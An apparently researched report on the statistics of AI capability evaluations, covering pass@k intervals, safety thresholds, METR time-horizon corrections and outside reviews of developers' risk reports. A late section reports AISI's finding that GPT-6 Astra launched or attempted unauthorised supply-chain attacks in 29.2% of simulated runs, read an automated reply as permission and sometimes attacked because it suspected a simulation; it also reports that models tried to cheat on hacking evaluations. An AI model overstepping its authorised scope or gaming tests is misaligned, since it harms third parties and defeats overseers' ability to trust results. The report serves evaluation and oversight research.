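Stopping early based on the results can have a larger effect on comparisons. If two models are equally good, a single comparison at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a difference appears, the chance rises to about 14%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this. Evaluators who need to look early, perhaps because each attempt is expensive, can use sequential methods, which use a wider interval at each look to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

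## How should an uncertain estimate be reported and compared with a safety threshold?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving out uncertainty matters more in safety work than in ranking chatbots, because a score just below a safety threshold may be compatible with a true value well above it.

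### What researchers and developers report now

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a relevant new benchmark. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

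The review also found that few benchmarks choose their tasks at random, although a standard error for a wider class of tasks assumes they do. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. For most benchmarks, an interval for "similar tasks" therefore depends on a guess that the chosen tasks are typical.

Bean and colleagues covered only peer-reviewed papers, so their 16% doesn't describe the system cards that developers publish with new models. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post that includes the statistician's views, criticized system cards in general for still lacking intervals. It quotes Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, as saying that the company measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on convention, laziness and the wish to write for a worldwide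 audience.

Sanders also pointed out that sample size can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a test has 150 questions on three topics, and the model answers each question ten times. The sample size could be 1,500 answers, 150 questions or 3 topics, and an error bar without a label doesn't show which one the developer used.

The three largest Western developers differ both in what they test and in how they have described their uncertainty. Epoch AI counted how many of the biological-risk evaluations in their model cards were benchmarks, by which it means closed questions that a computer can grade. The last column of the table combines Sanders's comment with the examples that Arawjo collected:

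| Developer | Benchmarks as a share of biorisk evaluations | How it has described uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 50% | Measures it internally, according to Sanders in 2025 |
| Anthropic | About 40% | Bootstrap "within problems", with no confidence level |
| Google DeepMind | About 80% | Plus or minus a standard error, for a mathematics system |

Multiple-choice questions are a weak guide to what someone could do in a laboratory, so a high share of benchmarks isn't a sign of better testing. But Epoch AI found that benchmarks were the only evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret. Readers have to rely more on the developer's description when a test is more realistic, and for the evaluations that weren't benchmarks, the cards gave too little information to work out what the measured performance corresponded to.

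### What a complete report states

Imagine that an evaluator tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model can solve at least 20% of such tasks within ten attempts. The evaluator runs 40 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model solves six of them at least once, so its average pass@10 is 15%. A complete report of this result would contain nine items:

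| Item | Entry in this example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Average pass@10 over flaws of this kind, not just these 40 | The same results give different intervals for the two |
| k and n | Both are 10 | Scores rise with k, and n limits which k the data can support |
| Setup | Model version, prompt, tools, temperature, 2 million tokens per attempt | A different setup has a different success probability |
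| Scorer checks | A person read all 9 accepted attempts and 100 of the 391 rejected ones, and found no mistakes | The interval leaves out scoring errors |
| Interval | 5.7% to 29.8% (95%, Clopper–Pearson), covering the choice of tasks and luck in the attempts | Unlabelled bars can differ in width by a factor of two or more |
| Per-task counts | 34 tasks with no successes, 4 with one, 1 with two, 1 with three | Readers can recompute the score and try other methods |
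| Stopping rule | 400 attempts, fixed in advance | Stopping on a low or high result biases the score |
| Setups tried | Three prompts, compared on ten other tasks | The best of several results is usually too high |
| Extrapolation | Pass@100 is between 6% and 97% | Nobody made 100 attempts at any task |

The target quantity comes first because the same results can look harmless or worrying depending on which quantity the evaluator picks. Here the model succeeded in 9 of 400 attempts, so its pass@1 is 2.25%, but its pass@10 is 15%. Google DeepMind once gave a model a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A threshold that doesn't specify k would let a developer choose between such numbers after seeing both.

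Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published in November 2026, defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a test of specific capabilities. Pass@k estimates of hacking skill are capability tests, but much of the advice applies to them as well. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's three priorities are to define what the test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends documenting the test configuration so that other people can reproduce the result.

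Checking a scorer properly requires reading more attempts than in the example. The person who read 100 of the 391 rejected attempts found no missed successes, but at one-sided 95% confidence, the other 291 could still contain about ten, which is more than the nine successes the scorer found.

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying for its grants to report how often the grader agrees with human experts and to avoid letting a model grade itself or related models. When successes are rare, an overall agreement rate isn't enough. If 2% of attempts really succeed, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. The report should therefore give the rates of false successes and false failures separately.

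Per-task counts take up little space and let a reader calculate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to n, as well as intervals other than the one the evaluator chose. Totals don't allow all of these calculations. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 260 of 262 tasks on SRE-Bench, which is enough to calculate an interval for its pass@4 but not to calculate its pass@1 or pass^4.

The range for pass@100 in the last row comes from the bound that Singh and Singh derived from the share of unsolved tasks. Their proposed reporting standard separates direct estimates, identified sets, and forecasts that depend on a statistical model. For example, fitting a beta-binomial model to these 40 tasks would produce a single forecast for pass@100, which could look as solid in a table as the measured 15%. Singh and Singh also want evaluators to state whether they intend an interval to cover the true value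 or the whole identified set, since covering the whole set generally requires a wider interval.

### Where the advice conflicts

Published advice differs on how to use repeated attempts. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic recommends running several attempts and averaging the scores to reduce noise. For dangerous capabilities, it once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised much higher. The average better describes what a typical user will experience, while the one-in-ten rule is better at detecting an ability that further work could bring out. Even that rule would often miss a model with a success rate of exactly 10%.

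Anthropic warns against small changes in prompt or format because they add variation between runs, while Bean and colleagues recommend including reworded versions of tasks because models are sensitive to wording. Evaluators can follow both recommendations if they plan the variations, report the results for each wording and don't change the wording halfway through.

The most awkward conflict is over whether to publish the tasks. Anthropic asks researchers to release enough code and data for a third party to reproduce the results. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some tasks, because a model whose training data included a benchmark may have memorized the answers. Publishing tasks about weapons or cyberattacks can also be dangerous. Per-task counts avoid part of this problem, since an evaluator can publish the number of successes on each of tasks 1 to 40 without revealing the tasks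 themselves. Outsiders could then check the statistics but not rerun the test.

Guidance differs somewhat on how many tasks a test needs. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-chosen set of tasks can be a better measure than a large one. If the tasks come from a poor source, adding more of them narrows the interval around the wrong quantity.

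### Present, absent or undecided

An evaluator should compare the threshold with the range of values that fit the data, because the true value could be higher or lower than the estimate. If the lower limit of that range is above the threshold, the model probably has the capability. To claim that the model is below the threshold, the evaluator needs an upper limit below it.

Each claim can be wrong in only one direction, so the evaluator can use one-sided limits. In the example with 6 tasks solved out of 40, the one-sided 95% limits for pass@10 are about 7% and 27%. The estimate of 15% is below the 20% threshold, but the upper limit is above it, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A model with a true pass@10 of exactly 20% would solve 6 or fewer tasks in 29% of such tests.

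The lower limit is well below 20%, so the test doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold either. With 40 tasks, many results are undecided in this way:

| Tasks solved, out of 40 | Estimated pass@10 | Conclusion about the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0% to 7.5% | Below it |
| 4 to 12 | 10% to 30% | Undecided |
| 13 or more | 32.5% or more | Above it |

The developer has to decide in advance what to do about results in the middle row. If it adds safeguards only when a test shows that the model has passed the threshold, it won't add them until the model scores 32.5%. If it adds them unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold, it will add them at a score of 10%. The official threshold is 20% in both cases, but the rule for undecided results affects what the developer does more than raising the threshold from 20% to 25% would.

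Which rule is better depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience users and delay a product, while a missed capability could help someone attack a hospital. When the second mistake is much worse, it makes sense to treat undecided results as if the model had reached the threshold, and perhaps to require more than 95% confidence. At 99%, the upper limit in the example rises to about 33%, and the evaluator could rule out 20% only if the model solved no more than two of the 40 tasks.

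The two rules also give developers different incentives for how much to test. A developer that must add safeguards unless it can rule a capability out will want more tasks and attempts, because a small test will almost certainly be inconclusive. If safeguards are required only once the capability is shown to be present, a small test favours the developer, because an inconclusive result doesn't trigger them.

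Comparing the point estimate with the threshold and ignoring the limits is a poor compromise. A model with a true pass@10 of exactly 20% would score below 20% in about 44% of tests. Developers often test several snapshots, or saved versions, of a model during training. If five snapshots are all exactly at the threshold and the developer tests each on a fresh set of tasks, there is a 94% chance that at least one scores below 20%, and a 13% chance that at least one has an upper limit below 20%. Because 13% is still higher than the intended 5%, a report should say how many snapshots the developer tested and what it did with the ones that failed.

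Ordinary error bars can hide how gradual these differences are. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes Correll and Gleicher's finding that people tend to treat values as simply inside or outside an error bar. Arawjo suggests drawing the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out towards the 99.9% limits. On a chart with a threshold line, readers could then see whether the line is just beyond the 95% limit or far beyond anything the data support.

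### Planning the number of tasks and attempts

Evaluators can work out before a test whether it is likely to settle the question. They need the threshold, t, and a guess at the model's true value, a. If each task has one yes-or-no result, such as whether any of ten attempts succeeded, the number of tasks, M, that gives an 80% chance of ruling out the threshold at 95% confidence is roughly:

M = [1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))]² / (t − a)²

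The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For small numbers an exact calculation is better, and for the 20% threshold it gives the first three figures in this table:

| True pass@10 | Tasks needed | Attempts, at ten per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 140 |
| 5% | 30 | 300 |
| 10% | 82 | 820 |
| 15% | About 370 | About 3,700 |

The number of tasks needed to rule out the threshold rises steeply as the model's true pass@10 approaches it. With the 40 tasks in the example, the evaluator would have only a 42% chance of ruling out the threshold if the true pass@10 were 10%. If it is 15%, as the result suggests, a conclusive test would need about nine times as many tasks, and the developer might sensibly decide that the safeguards would cost less than the test.

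These calculations use ten attempts per task, the smallest number that can measure pass@10. More attempts make each task's result less noisy, so the evaluator can manage with fewer tasks. Suppose a quarter of the tasks have a success probability of 0.1 per attempt and the rest are impossible, which gives an average pass@10 of about 16%. The two-level variance formula then shows several ways to get a standard error of 3 points for the wider class of tasks:

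| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 1,520 |
| 20 | 113 | 2,260 |
| 50 | 97 | 4,850 |
| 100 | 93 | 9,300 |

Of the four plans, ten attempts per task is the cheapest if new tasks are free, and 20 is the cheapest if a new task costs as much as 100 attempts. Going from 50 to 100 attempts per task reduces the number of tasks needed by only four, because at 50 attempts almost all the uncertainty already comes from the choice of tasks.

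These figures also help in judging Anthropic's rule of thumb. With one yes-or-no result per item and a score near 50%, 100 independent items give a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, and 1,000 items give about 3 points. Those margins are small enough to show that one model is much safer than another, but they may be too large to show that a score is a few points below a threshold.

Plans of this kind are not practical for the most realistic tests. Nobody is likely to build 82 simulated company networks, and even on a single network, ruling out a pass@10 of 10% would take hundreds of failures in a row. Evaluators can instead measure progress through the steps of the attack, or choose a threshold that a single success would cross. A test with such a threshold can show that the capability is present but is unlikely to rule it out.

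### How developers' frameworks decide

The large developers have written frameworks that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Critical is its highest level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The following month it classified Astra as Critical.

The August statement is about an upper limit. It means that the evidence was compatible with a Critical capability, not that anyone had demonstrated one. Acting on such a statement is cautious because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. But "cannot rule out" tells readers little unless they also know how thoroughly the developer tested the model, because a few failed attempts rule out almost nothing, even if the model is very bad at the task.

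OpenAI probably didn't reach its conclusion by calculating a confidence limit. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a combination of automated tests and deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. An interval formula can't cover the whole judgement, because an expert's opinion has no n or k.

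Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves still more to judgement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the third version, argues that the policy is basically designed around flexibility and a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the commentary concludes that the policy depends on trust and calls it a plan of action, not a set of commitments. It welcomes the Risk Reports that Anthropic is to publish every three to six months, with its evidence, threat models and reviews of past decisions. A written argument can include evidence that a threshold on one benchmark would miss, but it is harder for an outsider to show that an argument has failed than that a score has passed 20%.

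Developers can reasonably object to basing these decisions on a confidence limit. No benchmark captures everything that makes a model dangerous, and the threshold itself is a guess. Nobody knows whether real harm begins when a model can solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks or 60%. A team that has read the model's attempts, talked to experts and watched people try to misuse it may know much more than they could learn from a score. On this view, a precise calculation about one benchmark makes the decision look more rigorous than it is. Batalis makes a related point about laboratory science, where no single experiment has to answer every question and researchers build a case from several complementary ones.

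The objection is right that the decision shouldn't rest on a confidence limit alone, but people who weigh many kinds of evidence still need to know how much weight each one deserves. Suppose the experts think a model either can't do a task or succeeds in 10% of attempts, and they consider the two equally likely. After ten failures, they should still see about a 26% chance that the model can do the task, but after 50 failures, only about 0.5%. A system card would report both results as a score of 0%, and a team that saw only the score couldn't tell the weak evidence from the strong.

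Having many kinds of evidence helps less when they share a flaw. Five evaluations that use the same weak setup can all wrongly indicate that a model is harmless. Judgement is also easier to bias than a calculation, especially when a release date is close and the result is inconclusive. A developer can still use judgement but reduce this risk by writing down, before the tests begin, which results would lead it to conclude that the model had reached the threshold. If it later decides otherwise, it can publish its reasons, and readers can compare them with the original plan.

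## How do outsiders check capability claims, and what have they found?

People outside a developer can check a capability claim in four ways. They can recompute the result from per-task counts, review the methods or a draft report, rerun the evaluation, or design a new one. Each check needs different help from the developer and detects different mistakes:

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can detect | What it usually misses |
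|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Per-task counts and the formulas used | Arithmetic errors, pooling, an interval for the wrong quantity | Scoring mistakes, a weak setup |
| Review | The draft, preferably unredacted, and staff who answer questions | Gaps in the argument, redactions that matter | Errors in the runs that nobody wrote down |
| Rerun | The model, tasks, scorer and software, and money for computing | Misconfigurations, lucky results | Flaws in the tasks or scorer, which the rerun repeats |
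| New evaluation | Access to the model, experts and time | Abilities or behaviour that the developer didn't test | Mistakes in its own design |

Singh and Singh recomputed results from the 10,000-attempt data, and OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues built new tasks to test the milestone method.

### Recomputing a result from per-task counts

Suppose a developer reports that a model has a pass@5 of 31% on hacking tasks, with a 95% interval of 23% to 40%. It concludes that the model is below its threshold of 50%. The plan was to make 20 attempts at each of eight tasks. A statistician checking this claim would first ask for the counts:

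| Task | Attempts | Successes | Estimated pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 20 each | 0 each | 0 |
| E | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| F | 20 | 2 | 0.45 |
| G | 16 | 4 | 0.82 |
| H | 20 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.31 |

The statistician would also want the written test plan, the method used to calculate the interval, a log of the time and model version of every attempt, and the transcripts.

The set-counting formula gives the values in the last column, which average 31%, matching the developer's figure. Pooling the attempts would have given 19 successes in 156 attempts and a pass@5 of 48%, so the counts also show that the developer did not pool them.

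Task G is four attempts short. If those attempts crashed and the developer dropped them, the statistician can try both extremes. Counting all four as failures lowers the average to 30%, and counting them as successes raises it to 33%, so the missing attempts hardly matter here. If the evaluator had instead decided to stop at the fourth success, the unbiased estimate of p would be 3/15, or 0.20, rather than 4/16, so the statistician needs to know the stopping rule. Unequal numbers of attempts can be legitimate. For example, AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

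The developer's arithmetic was right, but its interval of 23% to 40% is too narrow. Luck in the attempts gives a standard error of 4.4 points, which reproduces that interval, but the interval describes only these eight tasks. It also treats the results on tasks A to D as certain, although 20 failures in a row leave a pass@5 of up to 0.53 possible on each at one-sided 95% confidence. For hacking tasks of this kind in general, the standard error is 14 points, and a Student's t interval on the log-odds scale runs from about 9% to 69%, so the data can't rule out 50%. Even this wider interval is rough, because eight tasks are fewer than Arawjo's software accepts.

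Some published ranges show the spread between runs rather than a confidence interval. On a chart of progress through The Last Ones, its simulated company network, AISI shades the area between the worst and best of ten runs. More runs tend to widen this kind of range but narrow a confidence interval, so a reader who confused the two would misinterpret a wide band.

Leaving out one task at a time is a quick way to test how much the average depends on any single task. Without task H the average is 22%, and without task A it is 36%.

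Outsiders can use the log to find problems that don't show up in the totals. Suppose that ten of the 12 successes on task H came in the first ten attempts and two in the last ten. If p had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 1,400 such studies. Perhaps someone changed the prompt halfway through, or the servers slowed down. The 20 attempts don't share one success probability, so the developer has to explain what happened before anyone combines them.

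Finally, the statistician would have a hacking expert read the transcripts of all 19 successes and a sample of the failures. If the only success on task E turned out to be a scoring mistake, the average would fall to 28%.

### Have statisticians done this for a safety claim?

It is unclear whether any professional statistician, statistical society or statistics team has formally reviewed a developer's pass@k safety claim. Andrew Gelman commented on uncertainty in system cards in general but didn't audit a particular result. AISI publishes statistical tools, including HiBayES, which fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results, but these tools are not reviews of a developer's claim.

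The closest documented case involves a different measure, METR's time horizons. Barry, who describes himself as a statistician who does some work with METR, built a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model and discussed it on a public forum with an outside analyst who had also built one. The exchange was informal, nobody commissioned it, and it led to no verdict on whether a model was safe.

### METR's correction

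A time horizon comes from the same kind of data as pass@k. A model typically makes eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, and a scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits a curve that relates success to the time a skilled person needs:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

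Until 3 March 2026, the software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR found that this generally raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose we know that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at 8.4 hours if β = 0.65, and at 10.1 hours if β = 0.60. Few very long tasks are available to show which curve is right, so a small penalty on the slope can change the estimated 50% horizon a lot.

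METR published the correction itself and doesn't credit an outsider with finding the mistake. An outsider could have found it, though, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with the confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, and it didn't overturn any broad conclusion about progress.

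METR used the occasion to look for other weak points. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, varied much more than 20%:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 12.0 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Estimated adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
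| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5.3 hours |

The second row is odd because extra successes make the model look worse. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and removing them lets it fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner. An outsider could notice this by refitting the curve to altered data, but not by checking only the success counts.

The drop on private tasks raised the possibility that Opus 4.6 had seen the public ones in training. Most of the drop came from a few AI research engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time and its predecessor 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

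Running more attempts can't correct errors in the task lengths. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. It later calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The published intervals don't account for this error.

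### What outsiders found in METR's data

The outside analyst who compared notes with Barry refitted METR's public results using a method from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. Tasks that take people equally long differed greatly in difficulty for models. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The analyst also tried four assumptions about how ability grows, including steady growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. All four fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. This is a good reason to distrust narrow forecasts that extend the trend by several years, though it doesn't cast doubt on METR's measurements of existing models.

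METR had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was about 15 minutes. In the most surprising result, the analyst estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random. The gap arises because, when the success rate is already high, very hard tasks lower the average more than very easy ones raise it. Pooling attempts across tasks distorts pass@k for a similar reason.

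Barry agreed that the version for randomly picked tasks was the right one. But his own model put the 80% horizons of recent models at about twice METR's figures, while the analyst's estimates were far below METR's. Barry guessed that the analyst had mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. The public data label which tasks are which, so both could discuss the difference precisely. The data don't include each person's time, which the analyst would have needed to model that source of error properly. METR's headline numbers stayed the same, but the 80% figures now look much less certain than the 50% ones.

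Other critics have complained that METR's intervals are so wide that they overlap even for models with obviously different abilities, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals are wide, and one of the original study's main authors has written for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. But overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ when they attempted many of the same tasks, and METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Anyone could use the public data to make a paired comparison instead, by repeatedly resampling the shared tasks and refitting both models' curves to each resample.

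### Reviewing a developer's risk report

METR has also reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from particular models is low. These arguments combine test results with other evidence, so reviewers often have no single number to recompute.

The earliest of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging work in ways that lead to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials, and METR agreed with the assessment. Seeing both versions let METR judge whether the redactions hid anything important from the public.

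For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. Publishing both reviews is useful because outsiders can see what changed between the versions and what the reviewer caught, which they could not do if the developer fixed a draft privately.

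METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. The argument relied partly on a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and still had both criticisms after taking Anthropic's planned changes into account.

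Recomputing the survey's average answer would not have revealed the calibration problem. The reviewer had to know how similar surveys had performed.

Such a review starts from the developer's own argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead built its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not know whether the missing evidence would change the result.

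The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it didn't request one for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Rerunning an evaluation

Rerunning an evaluation can catch mistakes that can't be detected from the counts alone. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The counts from the faulty runs would have looked normal to a statistician, but someone who reran the test with the correct settings would have got different scores.

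The proper way to compare a rerun with the original score is to use the standard error of the difference between them, which is about 1.4 times that of either score when both studies are the same size. A common test instead checks whether the new score falls inside the original 95% interval. That test ignores the new score's own random error, so a rerun of the same size will fall outside the interval about 17% of the time even if nothing is wrong.

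The type of standard error matters too. A rerun on the same tasks has the same mix of easy and hard ones, so only luck in the attempts should make the scores differ. Suppose 100 tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each study makes four attempts per task. If both studies use the same setup, their scores will be within 5.7 points of each other 95% of the time. A checker who used the standard error for the wider class of tasks would accept a gap of up to 9.8 points, and could mistake an eight-point drop caused by a misconfiguration for bad luck.

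### Testing Astra for unsanctioned attacks

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI designed a new evaluation to measure how often the model would try, without authorisation, to plant malicious code in open-source software that a target uses (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). AISI based the evaluation on real incidents, including one during its own testing. It tests behaviour more than skill, but the result is a success-or-failure count like those behind pass@k.

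They prompted a language model to write 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult hacking challenge, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. The instructions name the systems in scope. Other models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no attack could do real harm. Each scenario ran five times, with up to 200 turns per run. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were off. Language models graded the transcripts, and researchers checked the grading.

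Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra delivered, or tried to deliver, malicious code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

A reader can partly recompute the results from these figures. The design implies 500 runs per model, and 146 of 500 is exactly 29.2%. No whole number of runs out of 500 rounds to 6.3%, so a few of Sol's runs are probably missing from its total. For example, 31 of 495 rounds to 6.3%.

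If Astra's 500 runs were independent, the 95% interval for its attack rate would be about 25% to 33%. But five runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. In the extreme case, where Astra either always or never attacks in a given scenario, the 500 runs give only 100 independent results, and the interval widens to about 20% to 38%. If the same were true of Sol, the interval for the difference between their rates would be roughly 13 to 33 percentage points. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between the two models on scenarios of this kind.

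The rates alone aren't enough to calculate the equivalent of pass@5, the share of scenarios in which Astra attacks at least once in five runs. Its 146 attacks could all have come from 30 scenarios or been spread over all 100, so that share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. That difference matters a lot to a company that runs an agent many times on similar jobs. A table of the number of attacks in each scenario would show the actual share.

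Souly and colleagues also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, they added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (95% interval about 37% to 66%) to 4 of 49 (about 2% to 20%). These intervals treat the runs as independent.

AISI could examine Astra's full reasoning as well as the outcomes. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

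That access also revealed the test's main weakness. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They had seen the problem in earlier versions of the evaluation, including the one used for the results in OpenAI's system card, and had since made the simulations more realistic. Astra's stated reasons weren't always reliable, though. It once called a string fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. Other features of the test push the rate down. For example, some runs hit the limit while Astra was still trying to create a fake account.

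AISI's result appears to conflict with OpenAI's own findings. The system card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, whereas AISI found nearly five times as many attacks. Both findings can be true, because AISI chose situations likely to provoke this behaviour and OpenAI used tasks from everyday work. Still, a reader who had seen only the system card would have had little reason to expect AISI's result, and could not have found it by recomputing OpenAI's counts. OpenAI's change log up to 29 September records no revision in response to AISI's report.

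### Errors in the outsiders' own tests

In late 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control in any of its runs.

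GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success probability in this setup is at least 78%, at one-sided 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is 76% without its unfinished run and 66% if that run counts as a failure. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut the run short, so leaving it out seems fair.

The larger error was a misconfigured router that let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the error itself. It still concluded that the models can take over a hardened network on their own, but the result now applies to an attacker who already has a foothold inside. AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside and from inside the network in the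 next version.

AISI also searched its hacking evaluations for cheating and found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). The lowest rate was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. A table of only successes and failures can't show which successes came from cheating, so outsiders also need the transcripts to check for it.

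## How independent are the outside checks, and who requires them?

Outsiders usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and nearly always need it to see the developer's own data. The developer can therefore influence a check without changing the statistics, by choosing who does it, how long they have and what they may publish.

### Who pays and who chooses

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company as "embedded" evaluators with access much like an employee's. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damaging finding could hurt its other work. Anthropic didn't respond when NPR asked about this conflict of interest, and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't mention it.

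METR has no such deal, but it has said that getting free use of AI companies' products and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. It says it takes no other payment from them or their staff. It also shares a building with some AI company employees, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Because METR has published these facts, readers can take the ties into account, though the ties remain.

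Evaluators with no ties to AI companies are hard to find, as the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

Financial conflicts of interest are a more general problem. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in a law journal, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting evaluations. The same results serve both as marketing and as evidence about whether the industry needs regulation.

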